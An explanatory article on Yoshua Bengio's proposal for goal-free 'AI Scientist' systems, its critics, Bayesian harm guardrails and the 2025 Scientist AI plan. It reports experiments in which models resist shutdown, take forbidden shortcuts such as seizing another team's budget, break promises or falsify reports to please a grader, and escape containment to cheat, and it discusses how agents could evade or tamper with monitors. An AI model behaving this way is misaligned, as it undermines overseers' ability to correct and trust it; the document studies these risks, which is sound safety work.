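# Yoshua Bengio's "AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?" and the proposal for AI without goals

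## What the May 2023 post proposed, and why

"AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?" is a blog post that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published on 7 May 2023. In it, he proposed building AI systems that explain the world and answer questions about it, but have no goals and take no actions. He argued that people could then get many of the benefits of very capable AI without first learning how to control a machine that pursues goals. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning. He has since rewritten the post, and in 2025 he turned the idea into a research plan, Scientist AI, with a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue it. The first version is short and leaves gaps that he later tried to fill, which makes it useful for identifying the idea's assumptions.

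### Goals, and the subgoals that come with them

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. A program that books a flight on request is an agent, unlike one that only lists flights. The *alignment problem* is how to make an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

Bengio began with the human version of the problem. Companies pollute the air in pursuit of profit, and societies restrain them imperfectly through laws, politics and limits on how much power one person or firm can gather. People also tend to adopt shared norms because they see the point of them or want approval, but machines have none of these restraints by default.

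Bengio's example of what could go wrong is an agent with the goal "cure cancer". No single step achieves that, so the agent makes up a subgoal, such as disrupting the molecular pathway that cancer cells use to evade the immune system. If human reproduction depends on the same pathway and nobody foresaw it, the cure would endanger the species, even though the agent followed its goal as worded. Wording the goal carefully would not help much, since nobody can guarantee that a language model understands a goal the way people do. Reinforcement learning, in which trainers reward good behaviour and penalise bad, can teach a system to avoid known kinds of harm, but the system's behaviour in new situations remains hard to predict.

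Bengio called this the instrumental goal problem. Most writers use *instrumental goal* more narrowly, for a subgoal that is useful for reaching almost any other goal. Avoiding shutdown fits this narrower meaning because it helps an agent sell shoes as much as it helps one cure cancer, so theorists expect it from agents of very different kinds. Disrupting the pathway does not fit, since it is useful for little besides curing cancer. Bengio did not mention shutdown in the original May 2023 post but added it in a revision.

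In 2023 Bengio claimed only that people cannot foresee an agent's subgoals and so cannot guarantee that they will be harmless. This is much weaker than predicting that agents will resist control, and easier to defend. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes the stronger claim. He argues that survival may help an agent with one of its goals, but the agent may have many, including respect for human preferences, and no one can infer what it will do until all its goals and their weights are specified. The objection does not refute Bengio's weaker premise, but that premise supports a weaker conclusion. The lack of a guarantee is a reason for caution with powerful agents, and how much caution depends on how often unwanted subgoals occur in practice.

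Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* Bengio recommended, had suggested agents that estimate their own uncertainty about what people want and act conservatively as a result. Bengio wanted more alignment research of that kind, but his own proposal was to avoid the alignment problem by building AI without goals.

### Knowledge without action

Bengio sees danger in AI systems that have goals and act on them by themselves. But much of what people hope to get from AI is knowledge, such as how a disease works, which therapy treats it, or which material could efficiently remove carbon dioxide from the air. He argues that a system that only builds theories and answers questions can supply this knowledge, so people can get these benefits without first solving the alignment problem.

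Bengio called such a system an AI Scientist, after an idealised scientist who works out explanations for what others have observed. Many people now use the phrase for agents that carry out research, which is close to the opposite. He acknowledged that an AI Scientist could not wash the dishes or build a gadget. The idea resembles an older one, tool AI, which gives people information or advice and leaves the acting to them. It faces the same objection, that agents are more useful and people will build them anyway.

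The argument depends on the system taking no actions and having no goals, and a system can have one of these properties without the other. A system whose only access to the world is a screen could still have a goal and choose its answers to further it, because people act on the answers. A system with no goal could print a plan that another program then carries out. Bengio's defence against the first possibility was the training method. He wrote that the algorithms would "focus purely on truth in a probabilistic sense", with no reference to goals and no attempt to please anyone, and that even the pursuit of knowledge would not be an explicit goal of the system. His only defence against the second was rules about what people may build and do, so the technical part of the argument depends mostly on the training.

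### Many theories, weighed against each other

Almost any set of observations fits more than one theory. An ideal scientist keeps all the theories that fit and gives each a probability, and Bayes' rule fixes what that probability should be:

P(theory | data) = P(data | theory) × P(theory) ÷ P(data)

P(theory) is the *prior*, the theory's probability before seeing the data, which is higher for simpler theories. P(data | theory) is the *likelihood*, the probability of seeing these data if the theory were true. P(data) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the theories, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 1. P(theory | data) is the *posterior*, the theory's probability given the data. To answer a question, the ideal scientist works out the answer under every theory and takes an average weighted by the posteriors. This average is the *posterior predictive*.

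An invented example shows the arithmetic. Theory A holds that a drug works in nearly everyone. Theory B holds that it works only in people with a certain gene variant. A is simpler, so it starts with a prior of 0.7, leaving 0.3 for B. A trial then produces results that had a probability of 0.2 under A and 0.6 under B.

| | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior | Patient's chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
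| Theory A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.4375 | 0.8 |
| Theory B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.5625 | 0.1 |

The products sum to 0.32, and dividing each by that sum gives the posteriors. The patient in the last column lacks the variant, so her averaged chance of recovery is 0.4375 × 0.8 + 0.5625 × 0.1, or about 0.41. A system that used only the likelier theory would have answered 0.1, which doesn't reflect that the evidence is nearly balanced.

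This sum takes a minute to compute with two theories, but it can't be computed over all the theories that might explain the data of biology, because nobody can list them. Bengio proposed training a large neural network to approximate the result. Rather than listing every theory, the network generates one at a time, at random, with each theory's probability of being drawn close to its posterior probability. In the drug example, it would produce theory A in roughly 44 of every 100 draws. A network can also learn to give the averaged answer directly.

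A network can be trained towards an answer that nobody can compute, and two of the four recent papers Bengio cited show how. Hollmann and colleagues trained TabPFN, a network for classifying small tables of data, on a great many artificial tables generated from randomly drawn rules. The network had to predict entries that the researchers hid. Since the rules came from a known prior, the network that predicts best on average is the one that gives the Bayesian answer. Deleu and colleagues, including Bengio, used generative flow networks, which learn to produce each candidate theory in proportion to a score. If the score is prior times likelihood, there is no need to compute the sum over all theories. These were small problems, however, and extending the methods to the whole of science would be a large step.

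### What "guaranteed" leaves out

Bengio wrote that as such networks grow and train for longer, "we are guaranteed that they will converge toward the Bayesian optimal answers", but this guarantee holds only under conditions he did not state.

The training objective must reach its best value exactly at the Bayesian answer, which the methods above ensure. The network must be big enough to represent that answer, and training must then find it. Theorems show that a large enough network can represent almost any function, but there is no general guarantee that the usual training method, which adjusts the network a little at a time to reduce its error, will find the best one. Finally, the training examples must cover the questions that people will later ask. A network can score very well on average and still be badly wrong on rare questions, and the questions that matter most for safety are likely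 to be rare.

Even if all of that holds, the network converges on the best answer given the prior and the data, which need not be the truth. If the two drug theories start at 0.5 each, the patient's estimated chance of recovery drops from 0.41 to 0.275, yet each figure is Bayes-optimal for its prior. If the true theory is a third one that the network cannot express, more training will not find it. *AI Scientists*, as it now stands on Bengio's site, concedes that the exact calculations are intractable and that many causal theories fit even an infinite dataset, but it keeps the word "guaranteed". That guarantee describes a limit. The safety of a real system depends on how far the system is from that limit, and the 2023 post offers no way to measure the distance.

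### People act, and states would have to agree

In Bengio's proposal, people ask the questions, decide what to do with the answers and carry the moral responsibility. They may ask the AI which experiment to run next, then decide whether to run it. In the drug example, a good answer would be to treat more patients who lack the variant, because the two theories' predictions differ most for them.

If scientists of this kind can deliver much of the benefit, society has less reason to accept the risk of what Bengio called "executives". He therefore suggested banning powerful autonomous systems that can act in the world unless their builders prove them safe. Anyone who wants a powerful agent would still have to solve the alignment problem, which the proposal only postpones.

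Bengio doubted that states could enforce such a ban. Autonomous systems might bring a military or commercial advantage, and people who want that advantage, or who don't see the danger, could ignore any guideline. He pointed to nuclear power and human cloning as areas where international agreements exist. But he thought this case would probably need more coordination than is usual in international politics, and wondered whether the present world order was suited to it. He hoped that rules against more immediate harms, such as the bills then before legislators in Canada and the EU, would lay the groundwork.

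The main American state laws on frontier AI stop far short of a ban. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York also forbids those developers to operate there without a current filing, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows that the filing covers owners, addresses and contacts and requires no proof of safety. Illinois will add independent audits, from January 2028 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The California and New York laws apply above a computing-power threshold, with extra duties above a revenue threshold. Neither law's rules depend on autonomy, so an AI Scientist would face the same rules as an agent of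 the same size.

### The premise about subgoals since 2023

In May 2023, the worry about unwanted subgoals was mostly theoretical. Researchers can now test for them in working agents, and the results support Bengio's premise, though less strongly than some headlines suggested.

The best-known experiment tested whether models resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose study Thorstad describes, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over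 every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%.

Thorstad is unimpressed because the evidence comes from one task with no harm at stake, and the persistent cases of resistance came mostly from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind also found that the resistance vanished in three leading models when the instructions explained how to shut down, or why. The DeepMind finding is the strongest objection. The shutdown would have interrupted the models' task, so a model that misread which instruction took priority would behave the same way as one that avoided shutdown as a means to an end. His complaint about the single model is weaker, since all three resisted heavily until someone told them not to.

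Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, designed their experiment to separate these explanations. They gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent must stop a cloud service from slowing down for lack of budget, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without finance's approval. The researchers tested each task under eight variants and ran each combination three times, for 1,680 runs in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), including some variants where the rules allowed it. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

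The variations are more informative than the total. Raising the stakes had no effect. When the official route was blocked and only the forbidden shortcut could finish the job, models took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4 of 210. Where the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it brought no advantage. As in the cancer example, the unwanted step appears because it serves the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, and the models did not take the shortcut in 173 of the 210 blocked runs.

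A different kind of unwanted goal can appear during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model does what its developers want or what it expects to be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Usually the two coincide, so the model's behaviour doesn't show which one it is following. The researchers therefore took versions of o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking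 a promise to a supervisor.

The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so what the model had learned about the grader came to affect its behavior far more over the run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a companion post by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), reports the same pattern on a second test, in which a model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports. The grader's approval can also replace the goal the developers intended instead of being a subgoal, a possibility that the cancer example does not cover. The versions tested were research checkpoints, and the released o3 had additional safety training.

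Longer reinforcement learning does not always lead to more instrumental behaviour. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave 76 test prompts to sixteen successive versions of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, and had another model judge whether the answers expressed ideas such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share that did was 25.0% before reinforcement learning and preference training, rose to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, and ended at 11.8%. Two judge models agreed on only 69% of the verdicts on average, and on 55% at the peak, so the height of that peak is uncertain. The study also scored what the model wrote, whereas the other experiments recorded what agents did.

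Bengio returned to the question on 11 September 2026 in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, after a summer of incidents in which agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. He suggests two causes, which he calls hypotheses. The first is that reinforcement learning makes a system behave as if rewards were still coming, and staying in operation and gaining control help such a system achieve almost any goal. The second is that models first learn by imitating an enormous amount of human writing, and the patterns they pick up include the goals of the people who wrote it. He expects the misbehaviour to grow more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change the principles on which they train their most advanced models.

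The point about imitation makes Bengio's own proposal harder to carry out. In 2023 he wrote as though a system would have no goals unless people gave it some. But an AI Scientist would need to learn from much the same human writing as today's models do. If goals can enter through that text, both the design and the training have to keep them out.

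## The first objections and Bengio's revised version of the post

Within a day of the post's publication, a reader copied all of it to LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. The reader thought the design was very close to tool AI and recommended an older essay by the writer Gwern Branwen as the best response to such proposals. Other users doubted that a system that only answers questions would continue to do only that, or that people would use its answers well. Bengio later rewrote the post, and in the new version he treats question answering as less safe than he did in the first.

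### Why tools might lose to agents

The debate over tool AI goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He discussed the idea in 2011, and in 2012 he made it one of his objections to the Singularity Institute, a research group working on AI risk. His example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the institute replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that tool AI sounds safe mainly because it is described in plain English. He argued that a system that explains plans has to choose between possible explanations, and if it does so by predicting their effect on the user's beliefs, it is already optimising something in the world. People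 also couldn't check the hardest answers. If the system proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they would have to trust that the protein folds as predicted.

The essay that the LessWrong reader recommended, Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is mostly about competition. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools for two reasons, the first being that agents are worth more to their users. People want to arrive at their destination more than they want good directions, and a person who approves every step slows the process down. If human review takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, better software can't make the system more than twice as fast. Reviewers also contribute less as the software improves. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided chess games between human-computer teams.

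Gwern's example from YouTube shows both the commercial appeal and the danger. The company replaced a model that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, which accounts for a recommendation's later effects. The lead researcher called it the "largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years" and said it could lead users towards a different state instead of offering them familiar content. Bengio hoped to do without this kind of AI, which earns more by changing what people want.

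Gwern also argues that agents will be better at answering questions, because they can choose what to compute and what to learn from. They can spend longer on the hard parts of a problem, pick the training examples that would teach them most, or run experiments. For example, suppose a system must find the point on a line where "no" turns into "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs on the order of a thousand random examples, but only about ten if it can test the midpoint of the remaining stretch each time. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which took it into positions that the records did not contain.

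Gwern adds a short proof that agents can never do worse than tools, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. The proof also does not cover safety, which was Bengio's reason for giving up some capability.

How much the argument weakens Bengio's proposal depends on what counts as an action. Gwern's list includes choices made inside the computer, such as which part of an input to focus on, and an AI Scientist could make most of those. Choosing its own training data is a less clear case, since Bengio did not want the system to have any explicit goal, even the pursuit of knowledge. The main conflict is over experiments. Bengio's system may suggest one, as Karnofsky's tool could suggest what data to collect, but a person has to decide whether to run it. Waiting a day for approval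 matters little in a drug trial that lasts a year, but it could be decisive in software or trading, where a machine could run thousands of trials in that day.

The commercial prediction has held up well. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, observed that the leading companies were increasingly focused on building general-purpose agents. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the same reason Gwern did, which is that users want agents, so building them makes business sense. The 80,000 Hours podcast, introducing its 2026 interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, said that the world's demand for agents had until recently been the biggest practical objection to his design.

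The prediction about capability is harder to judge. Large language models got much of their general ability from predicting a fixed collection of text, without running experiments or choosing what to read, which is how the tools Gwern describes learn. But developers then add reinforcement learning and let the models search the web and run code, so the finished products combine both approaches. The text also complicates the comparison because people with goals wrote it. Gwern had thought the possibility that a tool might plan like an agent was mostly theoretical, until GPT-3 imitated agents well after training only to predict text.

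### From answers to actions

Karnofsky described a tool as a program that calculates which action best achieves some aim, then summarises the calculation for the user. A programmer can turn it into an agent by changing only the second step to "execute the action". Readers made this point in 2012, and it came up again in 2023, when a reader suggested that an AI Scientist could become a component of something like AutoGPT, a program that used a language model to pursue goals by itself. Such a program repeatedly queries the network for the next step towards a goal, carries out the answer and reports the result back. The whole system therefore has a goal, even if the network inside it has none.

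This is a serious problem for the first version of the proposal, because better answers make the resulting agent more capable. Another reader pointed out that an agent that had escaped human control would not need to be very clever if it could ask an AI Scientist questions. In May 2023, Bengio's only defence against such uses was the ban on powerful autonomous systems, which he doubted states could enforce.

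People can also do harm with the answers. In a long annotated reply on LessWrong, one commenter argued that the proposal would speed up technology without improving the ethics of the people who use it. The commenter even suspected that agents might turn out better on balance, and thought that AI should eventually take over much of the moral reasoning too. Someone answered that an AI going out of control and a person misusing an AI are different problems, and that solving the first is worthwhile even if the second remains. That seems right, and the first version of the post promised little more. But it means that the case for an AI Scientist depends partly on who gets to ask the questions. Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a machine that answers questions would give its operator immense power.

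The best reply to these objections in the 2023 discussion was that agents would have to be restricted only until researchers solved the alignment problem, which an AI Scientist could help them do. Karnofsky had expected tool AI to help in the same way in 2012. Someone replied in 2023 that this assumes a solution exists. They accepted that the technical part might be feasible but doubted the social and political part, since most or all aligned AIs would be aligned with someone in particular. It is also unknown how long the restrictions would have to last, and the commercial pressure that Gwern describes would work against them throughout.

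### What Bengio changed

The revised post keeps the original title and date of May 2023. The new text was online by May 2025, but Bengio did not say when or why he made the changes, so the objections on LessWrong may not have influenced them.

In the first version, the AI Scientist built theories and answered questions, and Bengio considered both uses safe. In the revision, it only generates theories. A second neural network, trained only by the AI Scientist, answers questions. Bengio calls this network the "AI Agent" for the same reason that underlies the loop objection. The answer to "how do I achieve this goal?" is a plan. If the question also includes readings from cameras or other sensors, the answer can be the next action, and the network can direct a machine step by step.

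| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI Scientist does | Builds theories and answers questions | Generates theories |
| What answers questions | The AI Scientist | A separate network, the "AI Agent" |
| Experiments | The AI may suggest them and people decide | The model is a scientist who never does any |
| Powerful systems that act | A ban unless proven safe | The same ban, or a check on each action for harm |

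Bengio now compares the AI Scientist to a physicist who reads everything and never does an experiment. The AI would write up its theories in pieces the size of scientific papers, perhaps in language people can follow. He dropped the section on people and AI scientists working together, including the passage about asking the AI which experiment to run.

The split makes the safety claim more believable but the system considerably less useful. Someone who reads a theory must work out its consequences, and for many theories nobody can do that by hand. The laws of quantum physics fit on a page, but chemists need heavy computation to predict a molecule's behavior from them. There would be constant pressure to train the second network, and anyone with access to the first could do it. The split therefore provides a point at which access can be restricted.

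Bengio also added misuse to his list of dangers, giving disinformation, bioweapons and cyberattacks as examples, and wrote that an AI limited to scientific theories "avoids these issues altogether". That claim goes too far, because a theory of why one virus spreads more easily than another could help an attacker as well as a vaccine designer, even if the AI that produced it had no goals.

### Checking each action for harm

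The biggest addition is a way to use the AI Scientist's knowledge to make other systems safer. Developers normally test an AI on a finite number of questions before release, so they learn little about how it would answer the questions they did not try. Bengio proposes estimating the probability of major harm from each action as it comes up, and blocking the action if the estimate is above a small threshold that people choose. Bengio and others later called such a check a *guardrail*. The proposal gives Bengio an answer to Gwern, because the AI Scientist no longer has to compete with agents if it can supervise them.

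The check uses the Bayesian average over theories. As an example with invented figures, suppose an agent proposes to release an engineered bacterium that digests plastic waste, and three theories about what will happen to it fit the data.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bacterium soon dies out | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| It survives in some soils | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
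| It passes its new genes to other bacteria | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 |

The products add up to about 0.008, and three quarters of that comes from a theory that is 99% likely to be wrong. With a threshold of 0.001, the guardrail blocks the release. A model that relied only on the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.0001 and allow it. Bengio complains that current training methods can leave a network relying on a single theory when several fit the data, so that it is confidently wrong about cases like this one.

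The revised post does not address a difficulty in the design. The guardrail must answer the question "What is the probability that this action causes major harm?", but by Bengio's own division of labour the AI Scientist cannot answer it directly. The guardrail therefore needs a network of the second kind, which he considers less safe. Restricting that network to this one question and letting it return only a number would help, but developers could easily remove the restriction. Someone could replace "causes major harm" with "achieves my goal", try many actions and keep the one with the highest score, which is Karnofsky's first step.

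The average also has a weakness. If people set the threshold at 0.01, the release goes ahead even though one theory that fits the data gives a 60% chance of harm. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a February 2024 post, Bengio proposed rejecting an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm. His formula does not quite do this, because it compares the threshold with each number in the "product" column. None of these numbers can be larger than their sum, which is the average, so the formula blocks no action that the average would allow at the same threshold.

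### A bound on the true risk

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues took a better approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (August 2024). They looked for a number that the guardrail can calculate and that is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The true probability is the one given by the true theory, which nobody knows. Their first result is for data drawn independently from a source that never changes. The guardrail finds the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's probability of harm. In the example this is the gene-transfer theory, so the estimate is 0.6 and almost any threshold would block the release. The result holds once there are enough data, but the theorem does not specify how much is needed.

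An agent changes its surroundings as it acts, so its data come from a changing source. For this case, the guardrail shortlists each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all likelier ones, where α is a number between 0 and 1. The guardrail's estimate is the highest probability of harm given by any theory on the shortlist.

| α | Theories on the shortlist | Estimated probability of harm |
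|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Dies out | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | Dies out, survives | 0.02 |
| 0.005 | All three | 0.6 |

The guarantee depends on keeping the true theory on the shortlist. Misleading data can lower its posterior, but Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. They compare this to a share whose price does not rise on average. The chance that such a share ever reaches twenty times its starting price is at most one in twenty, because otherwise buying it would be profitable. If the true theory started with a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.005. Any α smaller than 0.005 then keeps it on the list, so the highest probability of harm under any theory on the list cannot be lower than the true one.

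This is a real theorem, and the 2023 post had nothing like it. It still requires the true theory to be among those considered, with a prior above zero. An unsigned critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, objects that without the true theory there is no guarantee at all, and that checking whether the true theory is included amounts to checking whether the AI understands the world well enough to be safe. The first point is correct. With independent data, the posterior will still concentrate on the available theories closest to the truth overall, but those could be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

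Bengio's February post contains a partial answer to the second point. It suggests including every theory that a computer program can express, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of length. This makes it much more plausible that the set contains the truth, but it also leads to extreme caution. A theory 1,000 bits long, about the length of a sentence of ordinary text, would have a prior of less than one in 10³⁰⁰. α must be even smaller to guarantee that the theory is kept, and the shortlist may then contain theories so improbable that some of them predict disaster from almost anything. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems.

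Their experiment shows the same trade-off on a small scale. An agent chooses among ten actions with unknown rewards, for up to 25 steps, and learns from the rewards it gets. If a single reward exceeds a set limit, an explosion ends the game. The actions with the highest rewards are therefore also the most dangerous, which the researchers intended as a model of the conflict between profit and safety. There are 1,024 possible theories of how the rewards work, few enough to calculate the posterior probability of each one exactly. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail and compared the results with those of a guardrail that knew the true theory.

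With α close to 0, the shortlist guardrail blocked nearly everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little and the agent often died. In between, it performed much like the simple average from the revised post, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. So the shortlist guardrail had no clear practical advantage over the simple average, even though only the guardrail had a theorem behind it. The theorem also did not cover most of the settings tested, because all 1,024 theories had the same prior, and in that case it gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001.

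Even a guardrail that knew the truth had another problem in the game. When the threshold allowed a 10% risk at each step, it often let the agent die, because 25 such risks together give a 93% chance of death. The threshold in the revised post has the same problem. An agent that takes a thousand actions, each with an independent risk just under 0.001, has about a 63% chance of causing major harm at least once. Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk over the agent's lifetime, so someone would have to set the threshold with the number of actions in mind.

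Outside such games, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and its mistakes could invalidate the guarantee. In his February post, Bengio calls missing theories the most dangerous kind of mistake. If the network never generates the gene-transfer theory, the estimated risk in the example falls from 0.008 to 0.002, and drawing more theories from the same network will not reveal the omission. He suggests searching more widely for theories and making sure that the network covers every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that people have missed too.

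An agent might also interfere with the evidence. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well. The first time the agent corrupts a record, the data will fit the second theory better, even though the first is correct. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α keeps both theories on the shortlist until then, so the guardrail can block the first attempt, provided that the correct theory counts tampering as harm. They leave open how to stop an agent from learning to find actions that the network wrongly rates as safe.

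## The 2025 Scientist AI plan and the founding of LawZero

In February 2025, Bengio and twelve co-authors combined the theory generator, the question-answering network, and the guardrail into one research plan and named the system Scientist AI. Their paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also defines agency, so readers can check what the design leaves out, and gives a schedule for building the system in stages. A few months later, Bengio founded LawZero to carry out the plan. By 2026, he had changed its aim from creating an alternative to agents to finding a way to build safe ones.

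### What makes a system an agent

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three properties that a system can have in varying degrees. *Affordances* are the actions available to it. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for some states of the world over others. *Intelligence* covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason. They argue that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. A driving system, for example, has goals and can act, but its knowledge covers little besides driving. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, so its designers restrict its affordances and goal-directedness.

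Goal-directedness is the hardest of the three to define. The paper's test is whether the system favours one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program does, because it prefers winning to losing. A program trained only to give accurate probabilities when sorting medical scans does not, but it would if its trainers gave one diagnosis twice the weight of the other. By this test, a language model trained only to predict text has no goals. Later training to please users gives it some, and even without that training, a suitable prompt can make the model write what a person with goals would write.

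Elsewhere in the paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that a model that imitates people may pick up human-like agency. The two claims are compatible only if the model's own preferences are separate from those of the people it imitates. That distinction matters little to someone who acts on the output, which could be the same in both cases.

The design keeps goals out mainly through training. Developers score the network on how well it explains a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens in the world after an answer affects the score. The network also keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next. The designers restrict its affordances by letting it output only probabilities. Given the prior and the data, each question has one correct probability, so the network has no room to choose an answer for its effect on people.

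Bengio and colleagues discuss two cases in which that last argument fails. First, if a question assumes something with zero probability, the calculation divides by zero and any answer is allowed, so the system should refuse the question. Second, an answer can change what it predicts. Suppose people trust the system and ask it how likely a bank is to fail this month. An answer of 5% would keep depositors calm, while 90% would make them withdraw their money, so either answer would be right once published. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for the probability on the assumption that the answer has no influence on the world. That restores a single answer, although publishing it could still make it wrong. A second copy of the system would check whether publication could do harm.

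A real network only approximates the correct probability, and a hidden agenda might influence its errors. The researchers argue that this is unlikely because simpler theories have higher prior probabilities. Ten extra bits of hidden instructions make a theory 1,024 times less probable. But this penalty applies only to the theories that the network writes down, and the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, could also contain an agenda. For the weights, the researchers make a weaker argument that a network with barely enough capacity to make its predictions would lose accuracy if it used some of that capacity to plan a takeover. They say that this threat needs more study, and Bengio addresses it directly in his 2026 safety argument.

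### Theories and questions

Scientist AI has a *world model*, which proposes theories, and an *inference machine*, which uses them to answer questions. In Bengio's revised post, the network that answers questions is outside the AI Scientist and is called the "AI Agent". The 2025 paper puts it inside the system and classifies it as non-agentic, for the reasons above. This restores the usefulness that the revised post gave up, but the safety of the whole system now depends on those reasons being right.

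The world model's theories are statements linked by cause and effect. In the paper's example, either rain or a sprinkler makes grass wet. Such a theory directly gives the probability of wet grass after rain. Inferring rain from wet grass is harder, because the answer depends on every other possible cause. Realistic questions have far too many possible causes to add up, so the researchers would train a neural network to estimate the result.

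The world model can generate training examples for the inference machine. It can produce any number of imaginary mornings, some with rain and some with sprinklers, and the inference machine learns from them to estimate the chance of rain given the state of the grass. Real data are then needed mainly to find good theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo practised on simulated games generated from those rules, so it is a reasonable example of learning from a model. Gwern used it as evidence for the advantages of agents, which is also reasonable because it chose its own moves.

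The comparison is weaker for science because AlphaGo's programmers already knew the rules of Go, while Scientist AI would have to discover the rules of the world. According to the paper, this approach has generally been less successful when the system has to learn its world model. Researchers had so far tried the methods for generating theories only on small problems.

If the methods do scale up, Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make Scientist AI safer, because its estimates will move closer to the correct probabilities. In current models, by contrast, they see deception increasing with computing power. Their claim still depends on the conditions that the 2023 post left out, though they now discuss the main one. They compare the search for theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where nobody can be sure of having found every peak without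 visiting every spot.

### What the system would be used for

In science, Scientist AI would suggest experiments for people to run, an idea Bengio had dropped from the revised post. It would favour experiments with a high *information gain*, meaning how much the result should reduce uncertainty about the theories. To estimate this, one network proposes an experiment, the world model samples a theory, and the inference machine samples a result that the theory makes likely. After many repetitions, another network learns which experiments would best distinguish between the theories. All of this happens inside the computer. A guardrail screens out dangerous or unethical proposals.

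The guardrail would also supervise other AI systems. It works much as in the revised post, but also considers different interpretations of a safety rule. For example, "Do not harm the patient" could refer only to injury or also to distress, and the guardrail can block an action that breaks the rule under either plausible reading. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it supervises, since a more capable agent might find ways around it. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio suggested that a guardrail could use less computing power than that system because it specialises in predicting harm. Nobody has shown how much it would need, which will largely determine whether a small organisation can build one.

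The third use is research into whether superintelligent agents can be safe and, if so, how to build them. Scientists could ask an existing agent for help, but it might give them code with a hidden back door. They would have more reason to trust a system without goals. The paper argues that people might eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend themselves against a dangerous one, so even in early 2025 the researchers did not rule out agents permanently.

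### Learning causes without acting

A long-standing objection to AI that only answers questions is that it cannot run experiments. This limitation matters most for learning about causes, because several causal theories can fit the same observations perfectly.

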